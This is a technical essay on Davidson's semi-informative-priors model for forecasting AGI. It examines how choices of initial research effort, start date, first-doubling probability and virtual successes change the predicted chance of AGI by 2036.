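There is a stronger case for counting all of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, because in the 1940s some of its researchers were already trying to explain or build intelligent behaviour. But a forecaster who adds their earlier work to R0 should also add the researchers still active in 1956 to that year's headcount.

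Much of the theory of statistics existed in 1956, but AI researchers adopted a good deal of it only decades later, so it is unclear when to count it. If it was worth 1,000 researcher-years, adding it to an R0 of 100 cuts the running example's count from 9.6 past doublings to 6.1. Adding it to the later total, when researchers took it up, raises the count by only 0.02. The model can't settle which to use, because it doesn't represent knowledge that exists but that nobody in the field is using.

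Early programming methods belong in R0 to the extent that AI researchers would otherwise have had to invent them. The case for including hardware is weaker. Davidson runs a separate count for computing power and averages the results, so adding hardware engineers to the research count would count the same progress twice.

A single R0 also averages over parts with very different histories. Colasuonno describes a contractor building its tenth four-engine aircraft with engines from another firm. The contractor has ten units of experience and the engine maker has forty, so a forecast that treats the engines as a tenth unit will be wrong. An AI program from 1956 likewise combined mature logic with programming techniques that were only a few years old.

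Earlier work can belong in R0 even if nobody doing it was aiming at AGI, because all that matters is whether it raised the starting level. A forecaster who believes that earlier thinkers were trying and failing to build AGI can account for that separately by increasing the initial difficulty, b. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's page, Davidson gives the example of a chance of 1 in 100 per trial in ancient times, followed by 139 failed trials before 1956. This is equivalent to starting in 1956 with a chance of 1 in 239. The footnote's general formula multiplies the number of failures by the number of virtual successes, but Davidson's updating rule divides by it, so the two agree only when there is one virtual success.

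### Whether R0 can be tuned to any answer

Choosing R0 involves many judgments, but if b stays fixed, changing R0 cannot produce whatever forecast one likes. With b at 20, the running example gives a 6.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if R0 is 1, and 7.5% if R0 is 100. The chance peaks at about 8.9% when R0 is near 9,000, then falls to 1.9% at a million. A very large inheritance removes past failures, but it also makes future doublings harder to achieve. An R0 of a millionth of a researcher-year still gives 4.1%.

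Davidson describes a related effect. A field that grows at 11% a year until 2020 and at 16% afterwards goes through fewer trials between 2020 and 2036 than a field that grew at 16% throughout, because its accumulated work is larger relative to its staff.

Even the peak of 8.9% depends on treating other fields inconsistently, by counting their contributions before 1956 but not after. If R0 is 10,000 because it includes contributions from older fields, and those contributions keep growing at 4.3% a year after 1956, they add about 138,000 researcher-years by 2020, more than AI's own 76,100. Past doublings then rise from 3.1 to 4.5, future doublings fall from 2.3 to 1.6, and the forecast drops from 8.9% to 6.3%.

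Each value of R0 also implies a pace of progress in 1956, which people who know the history can dispute. With φ at 0.5, an R0 of 10,000 implies that the ten researchers of 1956 improved AI technology by about 0.2% in their first year, while an R0 of 1 implies that they improved it about 130-fold.

The sceptic has a stronger case if the forecaster can also adjust b. An R0 of 1,000 with a b of 5 gives a 17.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, while an R0 of 1 with a b of 100 gives 2%, and most of that difference comes from b.

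## Choosing the year in which counting starts

All the counts so far start in 1956. Someone who thinks computers before 2000 were too weak for AGI might start in 2000 instead, and someone who thinks people have always tried to automate their work might start in ancient times. The start date determines which years without AGI count as failures. It is a separate choice from the initial effort, but the two are easy to confuse because a late start can leave out earlier research as well as earlier failures.

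### When failure is uninformative

Davidson defines the start date as a time such that failure to develop AGI before it gives us very little information about the chance of success after it. Failure can be uninformative because nobody was trying, or because the people who tried could not have succeeded, for example because their machines were too slow. Either way, we would expect failure whether AGI is easy or hard, so the failure doesn't help us tell which it is.

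Taken literally, this criterion only rules out dates that are too late. Even 5000 BC passes, because failure before then also provides very little evidence about AGI. The assumption that every trial after the start has the same chance of success rules out early dates. A year in which nobody did any research doesn't fit that assumption, and Davidson says in a footnote that such a year contains no trial. Together, the two requirements suggest choosing the latest date that passes the criterion.

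### Candidates from 1945 to 2015

Epoch AI considers 1945, the year of the first digital computer, a reasonable alternative to 1956. The computer made it possible to attempt AGI, but hardly anyone did in the next eleven years. The failure to achieve AGI in that period therefore provides little evidence, and the criterion allows a later start. In the running example, starting in 1945 would add 1.7 doublings if research had already been growing at 11% a year.

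By 1956 people were trying to build intelligent machines. The Dartmouth proposal, which Davidson quotes, rests on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. But starting the count in 1956 has a weakness. If AGI takes many steps that build on one another, nobody could have completed them all by 1957, so failure in that year would be as uninformative as failure in 1950.

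Davidson's first answer is to delay the start. A forecaster who thinks the field had no chance of success in its first ten years can start counting in 1966. He admits that this is not fully satisfactory, because the chance of success would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in one year. He also thinks that someone deeply uncertain about the difficulty of AGI should not give it a very low yearly chance for long, and that a delay of 30 years from 1956 is too long.

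He also tried modelling the gradual rise directly, as a sequence of steps of unknown difficulty that researchers must complete in order. If both models give the same chance of AGI within a century, the yearly chance in a ten-step model starts well below that in the simple model and overtakes it after about 50 years. In the step model, no single year is the right starting point, and 1966 is a rough approximation of a gradual change.

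The argument for starting in 2000 is that earlier hardware may have been too slow for AGI. According to Davidson, $1 billion could first buy machines performing 10^15 operations per second around 2000. That speed is his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of what it takes to match the human brain. If AGI needs at least that much, all earlier attempts were bound to fail, so their failure isn't evidence about how hard the research is.

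The date is uncertain because it depends on the spending limit and the estimate for the brain. A billion dollars was far beyond the budget of any AI project in 2000. Even in 2020, the computing behind OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Davidson estimates that the price of computing fell by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, or about one every six years. At that pace, a limit of $1 million instead of $1 billion moves the start to about 2017, and a limit of $100 billion moves it to the late 1980s. An error of a factor of ten in the estimate for the brain also shifts the start by six years.

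Starting the count in 2000 is also inconsistent with the thought experiment, because it uses an estimate of how much computing AGI requires. Davidson classes such estimates as inside-view evidence, which the person in the experiment, isolated since 1956, may not use. Davidson puts much less weight on late starts for calendar years and researcher-years, where he considers the reasoning less speculative in general, than in the separate count of computing power. His central forecast starts the researcher-year count only in 1956. The 15% weight on 2000 in the summary table applies to the computing count, according to the notes. Only the high-end forecast starts the researcher-year count in 2000.

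Counting could start even later, with the founding of laboratories that aim explicitly at AGI, such as DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, but this fits the criterion badly. AGI was already a central aim of the field in 1956, and the opening of a company does not show that earlier attempts could not have succeeded. One could argue for this starting point, which Davidson does not consider, on the grounds that most earlier AI researchers were working on narrower problems and the real attempt began with these companies.

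Failed doublings remain even if we count only the researchers who were aiming at AGI, which is the natural fix if the worry is that only some were. Suppose that 1% of AI research was directed at AGI until 2010 and 10% after that. In the running example, research directed at AGI then grows from about 270 researcher-years in 2010 to 5,200 in 2020, which is 4.3 doublings, compared with 1.5 for the field as a whole. Counting only this research raises the number of doublings since 1956 from 9.6 to 12.4, so there are more failed doublings, and about a third of the total now falls after 2010.

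### Resetting the failures or the stock

A forecaster who moves the start to 2000 stops counting the failures before that year. It is less clear whether the cumulative total should still include research done before then.

In the running example, if the stock of 1956 is the extrapolated 96 researcher-years, cumulative effort reaches about 9,450 researcher-years by the end of 2000 and 76,200 by the end of 2020. Keeping the earlier stock, the number of past doublings is

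log2(76,200/9,450) = 3.0

Suppose the forecaster also resets the stock, and starts from a single year's work by the field as it stood in 2000. The example has 987 researchers at the end of that year, so the new stock is 987 researcher-years. Another 66,800 follow by the end of 2020, and the count is

log2((987 + 66,800)/987) = 6.1

The second calculation gives twice as many failures for the same 20 years because it includes almost no research from before 2001.

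Resetting the stock to 1 researcher-year in 2000 is worse. It gives 16.0 doublings between 2000 and 2020, while the same convention gives 16.2 for the whole period since 1956. The forecaster excludes the first 44 years of failures but still counts nearly as many failures as if they had been included.

Davidson's method implies keeping the stock of researcher-years from before the start date. He defines a trial as a 1% increase in "the total researcher-years so far", and he counts that total from the infinite past, whatever the start date. He also assumes steady growth at the start date. With 987 researchers, that requires a stock of 987/0.1044, which is again 9,450 researcher-years.

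His published figures are consistent with keeping the earlier stock. The high-end forecast for a start in 2000 assumes growth of 16% a year and gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Keeping the earlier stock reproduces the 25%, while resetting it to a year's work would give 21%.

If the stock is kept, starting later also makes the initial effort matter much less. The table shows past doublings to the end of 2020 in the running example, for three estimates of the stock at the end of 1956.

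| Start (end of year) | Stock in 1956: 1 | Stock in 1956: 96 | Stock in 1956: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 6.3 |
| 1966 | 8.7 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 2000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2010 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Starting the count ten years later shrinks the gap between the first two columns from 6.6 doublings to 0.6. By the end of 1966 the field has done 176 researcher-years of work since 1956, so it hardly matters whether it began with 1 or 10. A forecaster who is unsure of the initial effort but believes that AGI was out of reach in the first decade can mostly ignore differences among small values. Large values still matter in 1966, and the result now depends more on the choice of year.

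### Starting in 1650 or 5000 BC

Davidson also considers starting the count in 1650 or 5000 BC. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. The argument for 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began, and AGI would automate all of it.

If every calendar year is a trial, a start in 5000 BC adds nearly 7,000 failures to the 64 since 1956. This treats a year in the Bronze Age as being as likely to produce AGI as a year in the 1990s. Davidson's remedy is to give early years less weight. He tries three measures, each scaled so that the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial:

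| Weight given to each year | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 |
|---|---|
| World population | 168 |
| Percentage growth of the world economy | 220 |
| Percentage growth of French GDP per person | 139 |

The last measure is a proxy for technological progress in leading countries. Davidson chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He expects the measure to understate ancient progress because that progress often led to a larger population instead of a richer one. Measures lower in the table are more relevant to technology but harder to estimate.

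The measures also define a trial differently. Weighting by population counts each person-year as an equal attempt, much like treating each researcher-year as a trial, which Davidson rejects for AI research. Weighting by percentage growth is close to counting doublings, because the result depends on how many times larger the economy became and hardly at all on how long this took. That measure gives 220 trials before 1956 and 64 since, so the world economy went through about 3.4 times as many doublings before 1956 as after.

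The weights cut thousands of failures to a couple of hundred, but even the lowest figure is more than twice the number of failures since 1956. By the criterion, these years belong before the start anyway, because a Roman engineer's failure to automate all work is almost no evidence of what programmers can do with computers. Davidson would give the project of turning lead into gold a much earlier start date than AGI, since people actually worked on it for centuries.

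### Whether early starts matter for researcher-years

Davidson does not repeat the weighting for researcher-years. He argues that early starts are less plausible there, because nobody was doing AI research before 1940. He adds that they would have a limited effect anyway, because "very few trials occur each year before 1940".

The second argument doesn't follow in a count of doublings. Very little research took place each year before 1940, but a doubling counts the same however little research it contains. If the headcount had always grown at 11% a year, cumulative effort would have doubled every 6.6 years before 1940, as it did afterwards. It would have grown from 1 researcher-year in 1913 to 96 in 1956, which is 6.6 doublings, compared with 9.6 from 1956 to 2020. Four of those 6.6 doublings would have come before 1940, by which time the total would have been 16 researcher-years.

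A much earlier start date gives an absurd count and brings back the problem of starting from zero. Extrapolating 11% annual growth back to 5000 BC gives more than a thousand doublings before 1956, nearly all of them when the stock was far smaller than one second of one person's work.

Davidson's claim can be true if the relevant stock of research grew much more slowly early on. If it grew 0.5% a year from 1650 to 1956, for example, starting in 1650 adds only 2.2 doublings. But then more than a fifth of the relevant research done by 1956 already existed in 1650. Someone who counts centuries of logic and mathematics as AI research might accept that, though they would then have to count later logic and mathematics too.

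Alternatively, one can take Davidson at his word and rerun the argument for calendar years. The 64 years since 1956 contain 9.6 doublings in the running example, so 139 to 220 weighted years before 1956 would add 21 to 33 more. With his central inputs, that roughly halves the forecast, a larger proportional fall than in the calendar-year version. The better reason to ignore early starts is that nobody was doing AI research then, which is the reason Davidson gives first.

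### Starting at a threshold

Counting can also start at a given amount of an input instead of a date. Davidson does this in one version of his computing count, which tracks the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He assumes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as the brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to test it. Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so at 10^15 operations per second the total is 10^21 operations. Counting begins with the first system whose development used that many operations.

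Starting the count at the threshold sets both the start date and the initial amount, and gives a reason for each. GPT-3 used about 300 times the threshold, so the count had reached 8.2 doublings by 2020. Starting instead from a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 gives about 59 doublings.

But the two-week figure is a guess, and the count is sensitive to it. If developers needed to run the system for a year, the threshold would be 26 times higher and only 3.5 of the 8.2 doublings would remain. The method also gives AGI no chance just below the threshold and its highest chance per doubling just above it. Davidson points out that the threshold contradicts another hypothesis he considers, that AGI might run on much less computing power than the brain. He gives late starts half the weight in his computing count.

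When research is measured in researcher-years, a threshold in computing power gives only the starting date, and the starting stock has to be counted from the research done before it. If the first run above 10^21 operations was around 2016, cumulative research in the running example has doubled only 0.6 times since then.

A threshold in research itself would supply both. Suppose AGI was impossible until the field had accumulated 1,000 researcher-years. In the running example, the stock grows from 96 in 1956 to 1,000 in the middle of 1979, then doubles 6.3 times by the end of 2020. Starting in 1956 with an initial stock of 1,000 gives the same count. However, nobody has an independent estimate of the minimum research AGI requires, like the one Carlsmith provides for computing.

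### Choosing the date after the fact

A sceptic can object that late starts are an excuse. After decades of failure, an enthusiast can always say that earlier attempts lacked something essential and restart the count. In the running example, the number of failures falls from 9.6 to 3.0 with a start in 2000, to 1.5 with a start in 2010, and to zero with a start today. Each restart also restores the original chance of success per doubling. If that chance is 1 in 20, counting from 1956 lowers it to about 1 in 27 by the end of 2000, and restarting then raises it back to 1 in 20.

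A late start is defensible if the reason for it does not depend on the failures. The hardware argument can meet this test, because an observer in 1956 could have asked whether the computers of the day were powerful enough. The Dartmouth proposal acknowledged that they might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but it said the main obstacle was a lack of good programs. So the founders of the field had thought of the argument for a late start but did not put much weight on it. The year 2000 comes from estimates made long afterwards.

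The best reply to the sceptic is to give each start date a weight before looking at the record, then update the weights to account for the failures so far. Davidson combines his forecasting rules in this way, and says that the initial weights should not reflect the failure to develop AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1956 and 2000, each with a starting chance of 1 in 20 per doubling. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 is b/(b + n), which is 20/29.6 (68%) for the 1956 start and 20/23 (87%) for the 2000 start. The weight on 2000 therefore rises from 50% to 56%. If it began at 15%, it would rise to 19%.

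The failures are evidence for a late start, because a late start made them less surprising. But they justify a shift of only a few percentage points, and abandoning 1956 altogether because AGI did not arrive goes much further than the evidence supports.

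## Setting the chance of success for the first doubling

A forecast that the first doubling has a 5% chance of producing AGI is definite only if the initial effort, R0, is specified, because R0 determines the size of that doubling. In the running example, the first doubling takes five weeks if R0 is 1 and 23 years if R0 is 1,000. A 5% chance is wildly optimistic for five weeks of work but fairly modest for 23 years.

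Nobody has collected data on how often the first doubling of research in a field achieves the field's main goal, so the chance has to be estimated indirectly. In his summary post, Davidson does this in two stages. He first estimates the chance of AGI per calendar year from the record of other ambitious projects, as if AI were a field of ordinary size and growth. He then adjusts for how fast AI research is actually growing.

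### The chance per calendar year

The yearly estimate draws on four reference classes, which are groups of projects or events that resemble AGI in some respect. Each suggests a value or a limit for the chance of AGI in the first year of serious work.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
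| High-impact technology that a scientific field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful research efforts, which took a median of 75 years. In the supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. The list of successes leaves out fields that failed. To allow for this, the conservative estimate gives a field like AI a 25% chance of achieving a central aim within 100 years. With one virtual success, a first-year chance of 1/300 gives this result, since 100/(299 + 100) is 25%.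 The optimistic estimate gives the field a 50% chance within 50 years.

The second class checks the method. If similar reasoning about every ambitious technology predicted implausibly many breakthroughs, the first-year chances would be too high. Davidson supposes that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that we should expect fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period. This limits the first-year chance to 1/100, and an expectation below 0.25 limits it to 1/300.

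The third class quantifies a common objection, that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Davidson assumes two transformative developments in history and weights each year by its technological progress, which gives an upper limit of 1/130. AGI must be less likely than this because it is only one of the developments that could transform society. However, there may be no past development with a comparable impact. The fourth class has the best data, from the research group AI Impacts, but proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

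Davidson combines the four classes by judgment. He favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He considers all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The central value matches the conservative estimate from the first class, so it depends heavily on the judgment that a serious field has about a one in four chance of reaching such a goal in a century. Reviewers suggested other classes, including the delay between the first idea of a technology and a working version, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, but Davidson was unsure what values these would give.

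Davidson has another reason for avoiding high values. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. If the first-year chance is 1/300 assuming AGI is possible, the failures up to 2020 raise the chance that it is impossible to only 23%. If the first-year chance is 1/20, they raise it to 52%. Davidson finds such a large shift implausible and takes it as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak reason to stay below 1/100.

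### From years to doublings

If AI research grew at the same rate as a typical field, counting research effort instead of years should leave the forecast unchanged, because the reference classes already reflect ordinary growth. Davidson therefore looks for the chance per doubling that reproduces the calendar-year forecast in a typical field. He takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for US research and development.

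With a first-year chance of 1/300, AGI has an even chance of arriving within 299 years. At 4.3% growth, cumulative effort doubles every ln 2/ln 1.043 = 16.46 years, so 299 years contain 299/16.46 = 18.2 doublings. This number is the initial difficulty, b. The initial chance per doubling is therefore 1/18.2, or 5.5%, which Davidson rounds to about 6%. The chance that AGI arrives during the first full doubling is slightly lower, 1/(18.2 + 1) or 5.2%, because the estimate falls while the doubling is under way.

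For any first-year chance f and typical growth rate g, the conversion is

b = (1/f − 1) × ln(1 + g)/ln 2

AI's growth rate enters the calculation only after this step. At 11% a year, AI research completes 18.2 doublings in 121 years, compared with 299 years for a typical field. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half years in a typical field.

The choice of 4.3% is partly arbitrary, as Davidson acknowledges. Ideally, the rate would be the average growth of the fields behind the first-year chance, but he did not collect those figures. Growth also varies a great deal between fields, and large fields dominate the national average. A few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could together produce 4.3%, and a small field like AI in 1956 should then be compared with the faster group. As an alternative he uses 8.6%, the high end of the growth rates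 of individual fields in the same data. (His appendix table for this rate has 4.3% in its heading by mistake.)

| First-year chance | b at 4.3% typical growth | b at 8.6% typical growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| 1/300 | 18.2 | 35.6 |
| 1/1000 | 60.7 | 118.9 |

Doubling the typical field's growth rate almost doubles b, which cuts the central chance per doubling from 5.5% to 2.8%. A field that grows faster goes through more doublings in the same 299 years, so each doubling gets a smaller share of the probability, and AI's 11% growth looks less exceptional. The range of first-year chances matters more, since it changes b by a factor of ten.

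### A chance per doubling or a chance per century

The conversion already implies a value for R0. Cumulative effort doubles every 16.5 years from the start only if the field begins with the stock given by backward extrapolation, which is 238 researcher-years for ten researchers and 4.3% growth. With a smaller stock, the early doublings come much faster. If R0 is 1 instead, a field that starts with ten researchers and grows at the same rate goes through 13.9 doublings in its first century rather than 6.1.

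A forecaster who wants a different R0 can then do one of two things. One is to keep the chance per doubling at 5.5%. The other is to keep the judgment that led to it, a 25% chance in the first 100 years of a typical field, and solve for b again. If the period contains m doublings and the target chance is c, the forecast formula with no past failures gives c = m/(b + m), so

b = m × (1 − c)/c

For a target of 25%, b is three times the number of doublings in the century. The table shows the results of both procedures for a typical field that begins with ten researchers and grows by 4.3% a year.

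| Initial effort R0 (researcher-years) | Doublings in the first 100 years | Chance of success in 100 years if b stays at 18.2 | b needed for a 25% chance | Initial chance per doubling with that b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 43% | 41.8 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 10.6 | 37% | 31.9 | 3.1% |
| 96 | 7.4 | 29% | 22.1 | 4.5% |
| 238 | 6.1 | 25% | 18.2 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 18% | 12.2 | 8.2% |

If b stays at 18.2, as in the third column, moving R0 from 238 to 1 raises the chance of success in the first century from 25% to 43%, even though the reference classes have not changed. Solving for b again prevents this, but it makes b depend on R0. A smaller R0 puts more doublings into the century, so each must have a smaller chance of success to keep the total at 25%. Lowering R0 and solving for b again increases both b and the number of past failures, so it reduces a forecast made in 2020 by more than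 lowering R0 with b fixed.

The row for 96 shows a small inconsistency in the conversion. Under Davidson's assumption of steady growth, ten researchers imply a stock of 238 researcher-years in the typical field but only 96 in AI, because AI grows faster. Someone who thinks researchers in 1956 inherited 96 researcher-years, regardless of what happened to the field afterwards, should use a b of 22.1 instead of 18.2.

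Solving for b uses the evidence more directly, because the most informative reference class concerns success within decades or a century. But setting the probability of success for the whole century does not determine how it is distributed over the years. With R0 = 1 and b = 41.8, the typical field has a 7.7% chance of success in its first year, nearly a third of its chance for the century. With R0 = 238, the first-year chance is 0.3%.

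With a small R0, b also depends on which target the forecaster uses. Under steady growth, a 25% chance in 100 years and a 50% chance in 299 years give the same b, apart from rounding. With R0 = 1, the first target gives a b of 42 and the second gives 26. Both targets come from the same first-year chance of 1/300, so the forecaster has no obvious reason to choose one over the other.

Estimating the chance per doubling directly would need different data. Davidson suggests, as future work, looking at how many researcher-years other ambitious goals required. That would avoid converting from calendar years, but each of those projects also had a starting stock of research. A forecaster who starts each project at one researcher-year will count more doublings before success than one who includes inherited research in the starting stock. The forecaster would therefore have to use the same rule for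 R0 in the comparison fields as in AI.

### Trading the starting point against the first chance

With one virtual success, b and n enter the forecast only as a sum, so a more optimistic initial chance can offset a smaller R0. A similar trade-off holds for any number of virtual successes, v. After n failed doublings, the estimated chance per doubling is

1/(b + n/v)

If the forecaster had also counted k earlier failures, the estimate would be

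1/(b + (n + k)/v) = 1/((b + k/v) + n/v)

The right-hand side is the estimate of someone who never counted the k failures but began with a difficulty of b + k/v. The two expressions are equal for every n, so both forecasters give the same chance of success to the next doubling, to the one after that if that fails, and so on. Counting k past failures therefore has the same effect on the forecast for every target year as raising b by k/v.

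For example, suppose Anna counts from 1 researcher-year and starts with a 1/12 chance of success per doubling, while Ben counts from 64 researcher-years and starts with 1/18. Both use one virtual success. By the time the field has done 64 researcher-years of work, Anna has counted six doublings without success, and her estimate has dropped to 1/18, the same as Ben's.

Similar combinations exist in the running example, but they match only approximately because a larger R0 adds a little to today's total. An R0 of 1 with an initial chance of 8.6%, an R0 of 96 with 5.5%, and an R0 of 1,000 with 4.6% all imply a chance of about 3.6% per doubling at the end of 2020. The expected number of future doublings is 2.4 in each case, so the forecasts for 2036 are almost identical.

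Davidson uses the same identity, with one virtual success, to move the start from ancient times to 1956 with a chance of 1/239. With half a virtual success, each of the 139 earlier failures counts double, so the equivalent chance is 1/378.

Anna and Ben agree about the future, but they began with very different beliefs. Anna's median estimate of the total research AGI would need was 2^12, or 4,096 researcher-years. Ben's was 64 × 2^18, or about 17 million. Anna's median rose to match Ben's after the field did 63 researcher-years of work without producing AGI. It is hard to see how so little work could justify so large a revision. The revision is this large because her counting rule treats the second researcher-year as a whole failed attempt.

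Someone who thought both views possible in 1956 could also use those failures to judge which is more likely. Anna gave only a 67% chance to reaching 64 researcher-years without AGI, while Ben was certain of it. If the two views began with equal weight, the weight on Anna's should fall from 50% to 40%. The identity therefore applies only to forecasters who have settled on one R0 and one b.

A smaller R0 requires a smaller b to match an R0 of 96 and a b of 18.2, but b cannot fall below zero. It reaches zero when R0 is about a three-thousandth of a researcher-year. Below that, the count includes so many early failures that no initial chance of success can make up for them.

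### Virtual successes and the general formula

To extend the forecast formula to other numbers of virtual successes, consider a very small increase in research, dx, measured in doublings, after x doublings have failed. Its chance of producing AGI is

dx/(b + x/v) = v dx/(vb + x)

To get the chance that every small increase between n and n + m doublings fails, we add up these chances and take the exponential of minus the sum:

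exp(−∫ v/(vb + x) dx) = ((vb + n)/(vb + n + m))^v

The chance of AGI by the target year is therefore

chance = 1 − ((vb + n)/(vb + n + m))^v

When v = 1, this becomes m/(b + n + m). For other values of v, b is no longer the median number of doublings. If v is 0.5, for example, the chance of success within the first b doublings is 42% instead of 50%.

The number of virtual successes, v, reflects how confident the forecaster is in the initial chance. If AGI closely resembled one group of projects that had all proved about equally difficult, v should be high, and a few failures should barely change the estimate. Davidson thinks it is more accurate to say that AGI loosely resembles several groups that differ from one another in difficulty, in which case v should be low.

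He chooses a range mainly by asking which revisions look reasonable. Suppose the initial chance is 1/100 a year and 50 years pass without success.

| Virtual successes | Estimate after 50 failures | Estimate after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Fifty years of failure are unsurprising if the yearly chance of success is 1/100, so Davidson considers a drop to 1/600 far too large. Such a drop would make sense only if AGI had to be either very easy or very hard. A hundred years of failure are somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 37%, so he considers a drop to only 1/110 too small. He finds the revisions for v = 1 most reasonable, followed by those for v = 0.5, and would be surprised if many people preferred values far outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

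Two weaker considerations support the same range. Davidson thinks the true yearly chance is more likely to lie between 0 and 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which requires v to be at most 1. Setting v = 1 also makes it easy to convert the initial chance into a median. Very large values have the further problem that failures lower the estimate less as v grows. In the limit, a forecaster who began with a yearly chance of 1/300 would still estimate 1/300 after 10,000 years of failed effort.

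One could also set confidence with the total number of virtual observations, successes plus failures. Davidson rejects this because it ties the size of a revision to the initial chance in an odd way. With 20 virtual observations, ten failures lower a chance of 1/2 to 1/3 and a chance of 1/500 to 1/750, even though ten failures are no surprise when the chance of success is 1/500. Fixing the number of virtual successes instead keeps the initial chance and the confidence separate.

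A lower v makes the choice of R0 more important. Each doubling a forecaster adds by starting from a smaller stock raises b by 1/v, so six extra doublings raise b by six when v is 1 and by twelve when v is 0.5. To agree with Ben at v = 0.5, Anna would have to start with a chance of 1/6 instead of 1/12.

The value of v also affects b when the forecaster fixes a cumulative chance of success. If b stays at 18.2, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the forecast for 2036 from about 8% to 6%. But it also lowers the chance of success in the first century. Keeping that chance at 25% requires reducing b to 15.6, which offsets part of the drop in the 2036 forecast.

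### The objection to a first trial

These calculations all assign a probability of success to the first small step of research, and critics doubt that such a probability means anything. A technology usually depends on earlier discoveries. Until these exist, attempts to build it have essentially no chance, and afterwards success may become nearly inevitable. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb. Thomas Edison's search for a filament resembled a series of similar trials, because his laboratory tested one material after another with little idea which would work, but it was short and followed decades of work on electric lamps by others. A count of doublings since 1956 is meant to cover the whole history of a technology, including the period when success was impossible.

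A related problem arises if AGI requires a sequence of breakthroughs. If it needs three, the chance of success should rise after each one, but the formula lowers it after every doubling that does not end in AGI.

Davidson's main reply is that the forecaster can drop the trials and directly judge the distribution they imply over the total research AGI will need. He develops this reply in an appendix and in a response to two of the report's academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI needs at most x doublings beyond R0 is x/(b + x), and the initial chance per doubling is the probability density at the distribution's lower end. Davidson concedes that, without the trials, there is no particular reason to prefer this family of distributions over others.

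This reading makes the inputs easier to question. With R0 = 96 and b = 18.2, a forecaster in 1956 gives a 10% chance that AGI needs at most 390 researcher-years in total, a 25% chance that it needs at most 6,400, and a 50% chance that it needs at most 28 million. In the running example, the field reaches 390 researcher-years in 1970 and 6,400 in 1997. Someone who thinks a 10% chance of AGI by 1970 is too high has a reason to change R0 or b, without needing an opinion about a first trial. The forecaster also gives a 25% chance that AGI needs more than 10^18 researcher-years, which is more than any human population could supply, so the distribution includes a substantial chance that people never build AGI.

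The reply does not fix the problem at the lower end, where the distribution is highest even though the field has hardly begun. Davidson addresses this by assuming that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own distribution. If two are required and each has a first-year chance of 1/100, the chance of completing both in the first year is only 1/10,000. But each has about a 50% chance within 100 years, so the chance of completing both in that time is still about 25%. The first-year chance is about 33 times lower than with a single achievement, while the calendar-year forecast for 2036 rises only from 4.2% to 5.4%. The forecast therefore depends much more on the chance over a century than on the chance in the first year, which is a good argument for setting the century figure and deriving the first-year figure from it.

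Davidson believes other reasonable distributions would also change the forecast by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument is not conclusive. The argument depends on holding the chance of success in the first 100 years fixed. A forecaster who instead fixes a low chance for the first 500 years, and assumes that AGI needs a hundred separate achievements, can get a much lower forecast. Davidson thinks this view deserves some weight but that being confident in it would be unreasonable.

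Requiring several achievements does not make a very small R0 plausible either. With R0 = 1, the typical field of ten researchers goes through 3.5 doublings in its first year. If it needs two achievements that each have an even chance within the century, those doublings give each a 20% chance, so the field has a 4% chance of completing both before its second year begins.

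## How much the forecast changes with these choices

### If the chance per doubling were known

Suppose the forecaster somehow knew the true chance of AGI per doubling. Past failures would then have nothing to teach, just as a run of bad throws tells a gambler nothing about a die that is certainly fair. Only future doublings would matter, and the forecast would be

chance of AGI by the target year = 1 − e^(−m/b)

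With b at 18.2 and 2.4 doublings expected between 2020 and 2036, the formula gives 12.4%. It contains neither R0 nor n. R0 still slightly affects m, but raising it from 1 to 1,000 researcher-years changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Davidson treats this case as the limit of his method as the number of virtual successes grows without bound.

The starting point affects the forecast when the forecaster has to learn the chance from experience. With one virtual success and no past failures, the forecast is m/(b + m), or 11.7%. That is a little below 12.4% because a failure in the next doubling would lower the estimate for the one after it. At this value of b, counting the 9.6 failed doublings since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop lowers the forecast by 3.7 points, to 8.0%. No start date can raise the forecast above 11.7%, as long as the total still includes the research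 done before that date.

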